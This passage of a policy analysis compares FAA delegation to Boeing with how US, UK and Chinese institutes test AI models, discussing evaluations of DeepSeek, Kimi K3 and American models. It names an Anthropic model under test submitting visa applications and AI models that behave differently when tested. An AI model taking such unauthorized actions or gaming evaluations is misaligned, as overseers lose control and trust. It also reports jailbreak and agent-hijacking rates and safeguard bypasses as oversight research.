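- Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each person Boeing nominates, within 30 days. A nominee may start work in the meantime, but the FAA must review that work if it rejects the person.
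- Company supervisors may not harass or threaten representatives, or give them other duties that get in the way of certification. The company must investigate complaints and report the outcome to the FAA.
- The FAA must assign its own specialists to advise the representatives, and neither side may stop them from talking to each other. Before the crashes, Boeing's guidelines had restricted such calls.

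Congress also tried to change how FAA managers behave. In 2019, FAA management had taken one week to reverse its specialists' refusal of a change to the 787's lightning protection. Managers can no longer receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. When a company appeals a decision, the head of aviation safety must answer in writing, and FAA staff may not discuss the case privately with the company.

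Much of the old arrangement survived. Boeing still chooses the candidates for its unit, and employs and pays them. The FAA must convene a team of specialists from several agencies for each new type certificate, but this requirement would not have covered the 737 MAX, which had an amended certificate. Congress ordered a study of whether manufacturers should lose the right to amend a certificate after a certain number of years, but set no limit itself. The FAA must inspect each company's unit regularly but audit it only once every seven years. Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX and won FAA approval for it in less than six years, so a whole programme could fit between two audits.

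The FAA was also slow to carry out the law. Congress wanted an expert panel on delegation within 30 days, but the panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. The FAA had until about January 2023 to require manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks, but by then it had only published a proposed rule.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

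Congress had required a panel of 24 people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and companies with delegated authority. The panel held more than 250 interviews, visited six Boeing sites and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Of the recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency accepted all of them.

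The panel credited Boeing with reorganising its certification unit, which had over 1,000 members, in a way that reduced the opportunities to interfere with representatives. But managers could still retaliate through representatives' pay and their ranking for furloughs. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and continued to report to the old ones. A representative's company supervisor, who influenced his or her salary and career, also took part in the annual review of the certification work. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees said they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns.

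Reporting a problem was also difficult. Employees did not trust Speak Up, Boeing's reporting programme, to keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these reports. In some cases, managers could be investigating complaints made by their own staff.

Interviews like these show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and the panel produced no figure comparable to Boeing's 2016 survey on undue pressure. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether the company's reforms were working, but Boeing supplied none. The panel's union representatives, including a leader of the Boeing machinists' union, may have had an interest in criticising management, but they could not have passed a recommendation alone because each one needed the support of 18 members.

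Boeing said it had taken "important steps" to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do (Fortune, 2024). However, the panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

The panel's criticism of the FAA is more relevant to leniency. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives, without consulting either. The panel did not date these cases, so they may predate the 2020 law. They follow the same pattern as the decisions on the rudder cable and the lightning protection. A rule protecting representatives from Boeing's managers would not have prevented them.

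FAA employees also asked representatives for information about suppliers and factory quality that was outside the representatives' delegated duties. The panel objected because this put the representatives in a difficult position. The requests also suggest that the FAA still depended on Boeing's staff to learn what was happening inside the company. Both organisations were losing experienced people.

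### The door plug accident and the limit on production

In January 2024, a month before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused emergency exit flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX mid-flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

The accident is poor evidence against delegation. The fault was in how Boeing built the aircraft, not in its design. The FAA had also been issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so its own staff had cleared this aircraft for delivery. An inspector who sees a finished aircraft is unlikely to notice missing bolts behind a cabin wall, though someone watching the repair might have noticed them.

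The FAA responded by limiting production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Airlines pay much of the price on delivery, so such a limit costs Boeing far more than most fines would. By the summer of 2026 the limit had risen to 47 a month, an increase of 108 aircraft a year (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). A regulator that simply protected its national champion would not have held back the company's best-selling product for so long, although the publicity after the accident would have made a mild response hard to defend.

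### How Boeing regained its authority

The FAA returned the task of issuing airworthiness certificates to Boeing in stages.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | It does the same for the 787 because of production quality problems |
| May 2025 | It renews Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA start issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks |
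| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft |

The FAA (2025) argued that the alternating weeks would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that employees could report problems without fear. The arrangement also allowed a comparison, because the FAA and Boeing were checking aircraft from the same factories. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months the two had made similar findings about production quality.

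This is better evidence than the FAA had for most of its earlier decisions on delegation, but the comparison has limits. Boeing's representatives knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and the announcement gave no defect counts. Rare faults would also be hard to detect. Suppose the two sides together checked 40 aircraft a month for eight months, or 320 in all, and one aircraft in 500 had a dangerous fault. The chance that neither side would meet a single such aircraft is

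(1 − 1/500)<sup>320</sup> ≈ 0.53.

The results could therefore match because there was nothing serious to find. If both sides tend to miss the same hidden faults, their findings will agree no matter how many aircraft they check.

At the end of 2026, Boeing's unit again had authority over finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and its ODA was due to run until the end of May 2028. FAA inspectors remained in the factories, and the agency said it would keep auditing production and assessing Boeing's safety culture.

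### The approval of the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA oversaw new designs more closely. It approved the MAX 7, the smallest version of the 737 MAX, on 3 August 2026. In its approval statement, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and other novel or safety-critical areas. It had known too little about these subjects in 2017. But the phrase also covers work that Boeing's representatives did and the FAA then reviewed, and the agency did not say how much it had delegated.

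The process took eight years and included 441 test flights, according to *EIGHT years later* (Corry, 2026). By the end, about 30 finished aircraft were waiting for delivery, and Southwest had ordered 256. Boeing had built aircraft before it had approval, as it had with the 787 wings, but this time the FAA made it change the design. The company had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat the inlet and weaken the structure around it, and update the flight-control software and cockpit alerts.

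The alerts had been a problem for Boeing since 2020, when Congress barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a system that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. In December 2022 Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and required extra safety features across the 737 MAX fleet instead. The exemption shows that Congress, like the FAA, will adjust a rule when it threatens an important product, even though supporters could argue that pilots are safer if all versions of an aircraft have similar cockpits.

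The FAA then certified the MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October 2026, which triggered the new requirements for the rest of the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). A software fault had come to light in late September, and the FAA wanted to examine it before deciding (*Die 737-MAX-Familie ist komplett*, 2026). Boeing said the fault could affect an automatic function on some 737 MAX aircraft after an aborted landing (*FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The FAA's review lasted only about three weeks. Still, the agency knew of the fault before it issued the certificate, whereas in the MCAS case it had approved the aircraft without hearing of Boeing's worst simulator result.

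### What foreign authorities now check themselves

American approval no longer means that a new Boeing can quickly enter service abroad. In early December 2026, Transport Canada and EASA were still validating the 737 MAX 10. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that Transport Canada had spent recent weeks flying its own tests near Seattle. The regulator expected to finish early in 2027, probably before EASA.

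Both authorities were reviewing safety features they had pressed for after the crashes. EASA wanted another source of angle-of-attack data, so that the aircraft would depend less on its two sensors. Canada wanted a simple way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Congress included both features in its 2022 requirements, so passengers on American airlines will also benefit from the foreign regulators' demands.

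The two authorities concentrate on the systems they distrust and still accept many of the FAA's findings on the rest of the aircraft. This saves effort, but it works best for dangers they already know about. EASA overlooked MCAS in the first validation because nobody had told it how important the system was, and the authorities could overlook another system that Boeing described as routine in the same way.

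Even selective checks take time. If Canada finishes no earlier than January 2027, WestJet, the first airline due to receive the MAX 10, will have waited at least ten weeks after the American approval. Neither Canada's regulator nor EASA appears to have published how many staff the checks require. The checks need test pilots and flight-control specialists, whom Canada and the EU have partly because they certify aircraft of their own. Most countries have no such staff and can only wait to see whether Canada and EASA agree with the FAA.

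Boeing's larger 777X will test the new approach further. Aeronautics Magazine's *Boeing 777X Certification Delayed Again as FAA Clears Path for 737 MAX* (2026) reported that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said in May 2026 that the agency would not certify the plane that year. After the FAA's longer review, foreign authorities will have to decide how much of it to repeat.

### The dispute over Gulfstream jets

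Independent checks can also lead to disputes between governments. In late January 2026, President Donald Trump accused Canada of refusing to certify four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company that competes with Canada's Bombardier. He wrote that the United States was "hereby decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada until Gulfstream had its approvals, and threatened a 50 percent tariff.

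He had no direct legal mandate to do this, according to the aviation data company ch-aviation. The FAA decides whether an aircraft is airworthy, and nobody had alleged that Bombardier's were unsafe. The Air Current, a trade publication, asked nearly a dozen officials and industry figures whether the post had any legal force, and none knew. The post potentially affected just over 2,000 active aircraft on the US register.

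Canada certified the jets within about four weeks, whether because it gave way or because it finished its work. It certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026), and the G700 and G800 roughly a week later. Gulfstream still had until the end of 2026 to prove to the FAA itself that the G700 and G800 fuel systems worked properly in icy conditions, as WTOP's *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026) reports.

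The icing question could explain why Canada had hesitated over the G700 and G800. It is a weaker explanation for the older models, which the FAA had approved in 2018 and 2019. EASA had accepted both, according to Private Jet Card Comparisons' *FAA caught off-guard by Trump call to 'decertify' Bombardier jets* (2026). Canada may have wanted to protect Bombardier, had technical objections, or given the work a low priority. The timing suggests that the threat sped up the approvals, but it does not show that Canada lowered its standard, since the FAA was also letting the newer jets fly while Gulfstream completed the icing work.

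After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Trump claimed that Canada had blocked Gulfstream for ten years to help its own manufacturer, and in September he threatened to stop sales of Bombardier jets in the United States. The Canadian Press' *Fact check* (2026) called the Gulfstream claim misleading. Canada had already certified all four models when Trump made it, and the delay could not have lasted ten years because the oldest model received its American approval only in 2018.

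A regulator is usually free to be strict with foreign manufacturers, but it loses that freedom when another country puts a tariff on its own country's manufacturers. Canada was reviewing the MAX 10 during the same trade dispute, so an early approval could now look like a concession and a late one like retaliation, regardless of what its test pilots found.

### Whether delegation returns as attention fades

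The worry that the FAA will gradually hand its work back to Boeing has a precedent, because the agency delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification as that programme went on. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress told the agency to make full use of delegation and set targets for faster certification. Congress repealed those provisions in 2020, when the crashes were still in the news. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in 2025, six years after the second crash.

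The FAA's case for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again rests partly on confidence in the company, which the agency says the trial period justified. Boeing said it would continue to work under FAA oversight. The decision matters for Boeing's plans to raise production, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), so the company has a commercial interest in it. Bedford also argued that inspectors could spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing, and the door plug accident supports him. His argument holds only if inspectors actually move to the factory floor, which the FAA could show by publishing how many hours they spend there.

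The slow pace is also evidence that the FAA did not merely wait for the public to lose interest. Boeing took seven years to recover full authority over 737 MAX certificates and four years for the 787, with a trial period before the final step. The July 2026 decision concerns whether a finished aircraft matches its design, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design itself. The FAA says it now does or reviews much more of the design work.

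The share of design findings delegated to Boeing would be a better measure of whether the FAA is returning to its old habits. The inspector general could reconstruct that share for the 737 MAX only because two crashes led to an audit. No comparable figure appears to be public for the MAX 7, MAX 10 or 777X.

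## How national AI institutes test developers from their own country

American and British AI developers can release new models without government approval. Both countries have an institute that tests advanced models, but developers submit theirs voluntarily. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published critical reports on Chinese models and much less about the American models it tests. China's internet regulator, by contrast, can keep a chatbot off the domestic market.

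| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | CAISI, for its own evaluations | The AI Security Institute | A national standard sets minimum tests for public chatbots |
| Who supplies the model? | The developer, voluntarily, unless anyone can download it | The developer, on the same terms | The developer, as a condition of offering it to the public |
| What does the public see? | Reports on Chinese models, little on recent American ones | Named results for some models | A list of registered services |
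| Who can order a remedy? | Other agencies, for example through export controls | Nobody at the institute | The internet regulator |

### CAISI's duties and its place in government

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and set out new duties:

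- It is the AI industry's main contact in the government for voluntary testing and joint research.
- It evaluates American and rival countries' systems and tracks how widely people use foreign ones.
- It looks for security flaws, hidden functions and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
- It represents American interests abroad against regulation of American technology that the department considers burdensome and unnecessary.

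The last duty makes CAISI an advocate for the companies it tests. Congress removed a similar conflict from the FAA in 1996, when it ended the agency's duty to promote aviation. The third duty applies only to foreign systems, so CAISI's instructions explain some of the difference between its reports on Chinese and American models.

CAISI is also small and has had unstable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements and most of its reports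 use the old one.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The KBA also answered to a ministry with an interest in its country's carmakers, but it had legal powers of its own. CAISI has none, so it puts pressure on developers mainly by publishing its findings.

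### What American developers hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

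The agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An ordinary chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only that version learns how well it refuses but may not find out what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The KBA never saw Volkswagen's engine software, so CAISI has better access in this respect. But CAISI cannot demand a model, and the developer knows far more about how it trained the model and what went wrong.

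A US presidential order in June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of hacking, but the government gained no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Outsiders know little about how this testing works in practice. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details remained confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.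 The public therefore cannot check whether a developer is allowed to influence the choice of tests, or what happens when a developer disputes a result.

### CAISI's report on DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec reported that the American models did better on almost every measure. The figures in this table come from GovConExec and from BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

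| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved | The best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, the American models with 8 percent |
| Hijacking (hidden instructions that take over a model working as an agent) | 12 times more likely with one DeepSeek model than with the American ones |
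| Repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times the American rate |
| Cost | One American model was on average 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best, with similar performance |

CAISI did not present these results neutrally. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, opened by saying that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of risks to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". If a German transport minister had described the KBA's test of Fiat in those terms, the measurements would have been harder to trust, even if they were correct.

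Eric Hartford, who builds modified versions of freely available models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the evaluation had found no backdoor and no sign that the models sent users' data to China. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. The 94 percent figure therefore matters less than it would for a closed model. CAISI also included one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, which partly answers this criticism. The hijacking result is still a practical concern for any business that lets the model read outside emails or web pages.

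The choice of tests is more open to question. CAISI tested both countries' models on political narratives, but the narratives were all Chinese, so Chinese developers were much more likely to score poorly. The test is defensible because Chinese law requires companies to keep their chatbots within the Communist Party's limits, but it does not measure whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

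Defenders of extra scrutiny argue that Chinese and American products are not comparable. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and removing it cost billions of dollars. The committee also warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argued that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. If these risks are real, CAISI is right to look for them. But its strictness towards a Chinese company is weak evidence of how it would treat an American company whose model had a similar fault.

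### The joint report on Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It included ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

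InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench scenarios, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the strongest American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

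The Moonshot assessment is harder to dismiss than the DeepSeek report because the UK's institute also took part and the tests measured something specific. The UK is an American ally, but it has no competing model of its own that would gain from a poor result for Moonshot.

A high score on these tests also means that a model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. American officials treated the scores as proof of national success, though the same figures could have supported a warning that American models were far better at breaking into computers than their Chinese rival. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the panic over Kimi should end and that the president's light regulation was working. Lutnick also cited the assessment. Because the assessment did not name the American models, readers could not tell which company's product posed the greatest risk.

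### What CAISI has published on American models

The institute was more open early on. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published tests of two named American models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, hacking and software development, and compared each model with earlier American ones. The American testers got past the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards in most cases, which they noted was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

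That finding resembles the jailbreaking result for DeepSeek, but the institute did not call it a risk to national security or advise anyone against using Claude. The comparison is imperfect because a different administration was in office and the two evaluations used different models and methods. The finding does show that CAISI's predecessor was willing to name an American company when publishing an unfavourable result.

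In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The report on Kimi K3 came out about six weeks later. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that not every American developer wanted less scrutiny.

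Favouritism would explain why CAISI published on a Chinese model and not on American ones, but there are at least two other explanations. A detailed report on an unreleased model's hacking abilities could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. CAISI also needs companies' permission to test their closed models and might lose access after a harsh report, whereas it can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission. The risk of losing access would give CAISI a reason to be gentle with any developer of closed models, even a foreign one.

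A staff shortage is a weaker explanation. It could explain why there are few reports, but CAISI had enough people to assess Kimi K3 and run the same tests on American models for comparison. CAISI could have published the American results, with the models named, once those models were on sale. An evaluation of an American open-weight model as detailed as its DeepSeek evaluation would be a better test of favouritism, because neither secrecy nor access would prevent it.

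### Export controls as a remedy

CAISI cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model, but the US government can stop one by other means. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. The KBA took no step this drastic against Volkswagen, whose type approvals stayed valid throughout.

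This is strong evidence that the government does not always protect its leading AI companies, but weaker evidence about how it treats a company it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says he had become a "MAGA bogeyman". The government also issued the order under its export and national security powers, which would be difficult to use against a fault that mainly harmed users, such as bad medical advice.

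### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had signed a CAISI agreement in May, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

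1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

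The accord had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on the following timetable, which Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
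| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies set the standards themselves and agreed to meet regularly to develop them. Each company also hires its own auditor. European approval authorities had to designate the technical services that carmakers chose and paid, and the FAA now vets the representatives Boeing nominates. The December timetable does not require a government body to approve the AI auditors, inspect their work or see their reports, and they have no binding deadline. An auditor who wants to keep the contract therefore has the same reason to avoid extra tests as a technical service did, but less supervision.

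The board committee offers some protection, because its members could act on a bad audit without waiting for the government. But they also owe duties to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. The internal teams depend on executives listening to them. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff warnings about safety months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems.

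It is unclear who will check that the companies keep their promises. ABC News reported that in early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that negotiated the deadlines. The task force had already shown that it would respond to a failure. It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

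The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and his vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Sacks saw the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". A voluntary deal can be made faster than a law can be passed. The EU, for example, needed more than two years after the diesel scandal to adopt its reform. The signatories accepted that a future law might make the measures compulsory. Until then, a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, though it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

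### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 and placed it in the department for science and technology. The institute has more money than CAISI but, like CAISI, has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It also does not certify that a model is safe.

Most of the leading models that Britain's AI institute tests come from American companies. Britain would lose few jobs if one of these companies had to withdraw a model, so the institute has less reason than CAISI, its American counterpart, to protect them. But it has reason to stay on good terms with them, because they can stop giving it access to models before release. The British government also wants them to invest in the country. EU states without carmakers were in a similar position, because they had no car industry of their own to protect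 but might still want the fees that carmakers paid for approvals.

AISI keeps much of its work private. In May 2024, for example, it published results for five models under colour names, so readers could not tell which companies' safeguards had failed. It has become more open about models' hacking abilities. In 2026 it published separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in December its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese and an American model by name.

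Staff compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, by having both attack three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. The two models did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It found that the four-to-seven-month gap had since broadly held.

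The British testers' article differs in tone from CAISI's report on DeepSeek. The testers described the benefits of open-weight models, such as private use and open research, before warning that nobody can recall one after its release. They also named the American model and said it was no longer Anthropic's best. Readers can use the article to judge the danger from either company's product, which they cannot do with the joint report on Kimi K3.

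### Whether Google DeepMind counts as a British developer

Google DeepMind complicates the claim that Britain tests only foreign developers. The company began in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014, and most of the profit goes to Google's American parent, Alphabet. Researchers in both Britain and the United States develop its Gemini models, so the aviation rule, which makes the country of design responsible, would not settle which country should judge them.

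Google DeepMind is a home developer for Britain in most of the ways that could encourage leniency, though Britain has less money at stake than the United States. A delayed Gemini release would cost Alphabet's shareholders far more than British taxpayers. But Google DeepMind employs many of Britain's best AI researchers, and in December 2025 the government signed a partnership with it that included a new automated laboratory in the UK.

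The institute has limited influence over Google. *TIME* reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public. An approval authority would have blocked the release. The institute had no power to do so, and the episode is therefore not evidence of whether it wanted to be lenient.

Britain could help distinguish favouritism from capture, which the car and aircraft cases could not do. Britain's institute works closely with Google DeepMind, but also with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success matters much less to Britain. If it published milder or fewer findings about Gemini than about equally capable models from the other two, familiarity with the industry would not explain the difference. CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind adds a second comparison, because both institutes can now test the same model. Both comparisons would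 require the institutes to publish results for named models.

### State testing in China

China has the closest equivalent to type approval. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test each model by putting questions to it before allowing the service to launch.

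A 2024 technical standard defines much of the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The first group of risks concerns threats to the political system, and others include discrimination and privacy violations.

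These rules are strict on domestic companies, but the government has obvious reasons to enforce them, because a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party harms the state's interests at home. A model that helps someone attack a foreign bank mostly harms people elsewhere, and a government that wanted to promote its AI exports would have less reason to look for that ability. The US House Homeland Security Committee argues that China uses state policy and capital to spread open-weight models and make other countries dependent on them. The committee is part of a rival country's legislature and is interpreting China's motives, but the Chinese state clearly does treat AI as a strategic industry.

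Other Chinese bodies study the dangers that concern CAISI and the UK institute. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models in July 2025 for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", although some needed stronger safeguards. In February 2025 Chinese research organisations also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them abroad. Neither body can stop a release, and the regulator with that power is mainly concerned with content.

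Foreign governments do not have to rely on these Chinese tests, because they can download the open-weight models and run their own, as CAISI and the UK institute did with Kimi K3. The closed models of American companies are harder to check independently. Foreign governments cannot examine the most capable ones before release without the developer's cooperation, just as no foreign aviation authority could examine a new Boeing without the company's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services in China.

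## What the car and aircraft cases predict for AI institutes

Government AI institutes judge important national companies using models and information that those companies supply, much as the KBA did with carmakers and the FAA with aircraft makers. If that dependence and the national interest made those regulators lenient, similar problems should appear in AI testing. The evidence is strongest that developers decide what an institute sees, and weakest on whether senior officials soften experts' findings, because outsiders can rarely observe that.

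### Who has already made the comparison

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the 737 MAX as a warning about delegation. It concludes from Boeing's case that companies should not certify themselves and that overseers without expertise become "rubber stamps". It calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check AI developers' safety claims. The paper says Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. The inspector general's figure was 87 percent of certification tasks, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and would gain work if audits became standard.

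*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the Volkswagen case to models that behave differently under test. Other papers draw on aviation more briefly. *Safety first?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) contrasts AI testing with tests of drugs and of car and aircraft engines, which are used in fairly predictable conditions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation and clinical trials as fields where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information reliable.

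These works are mainly about a company's influence on its evaluator, not a government's wish to protect a national champion. The last two predictions in the table and the application of the other four to government institutes are therefore new inferences from the car and aircraft cases.

| Prediction | Closest published argument | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
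| Outsiders or foreign authorities find serious faults first | Ferrara, on the road tests that exposed Volkswagen | Outsiders repeatedly reveal faults in models that the home institute had tested | The home institute finds most such faults before anyone else |
| The institute sees what the developer chooses to show | Brundage and colleagues; Ada Lovelace Institute | Developers withhold models or records, or release something different from what they submitted | The institute can obtain any version and record it wants |
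| Testing passes to the developer as work and competition grow | Brundage and colleagues, on delegation to Boeing | The institute's share of safety testing falls as releases multiply | Its share holds steady or rises |
| Superiors soften experts' findings | Brundage and colleagues, on overruled engineers | Drafts or testimony show officials weakening a conclusion without a technical reason | Critical findings about home models appear unchanged |
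| Foreign models get harsher or more public verdicts than home models | None known | Equally risky models get different treatment | Both get the same tests, wording and publicity |
| Other states can correct the home verdict only if they have access, skill and a market that matters | None known | Corrections come only from states with all three | A state without one of them gets a developer to fix a model |

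### Outsiders find serious faults first

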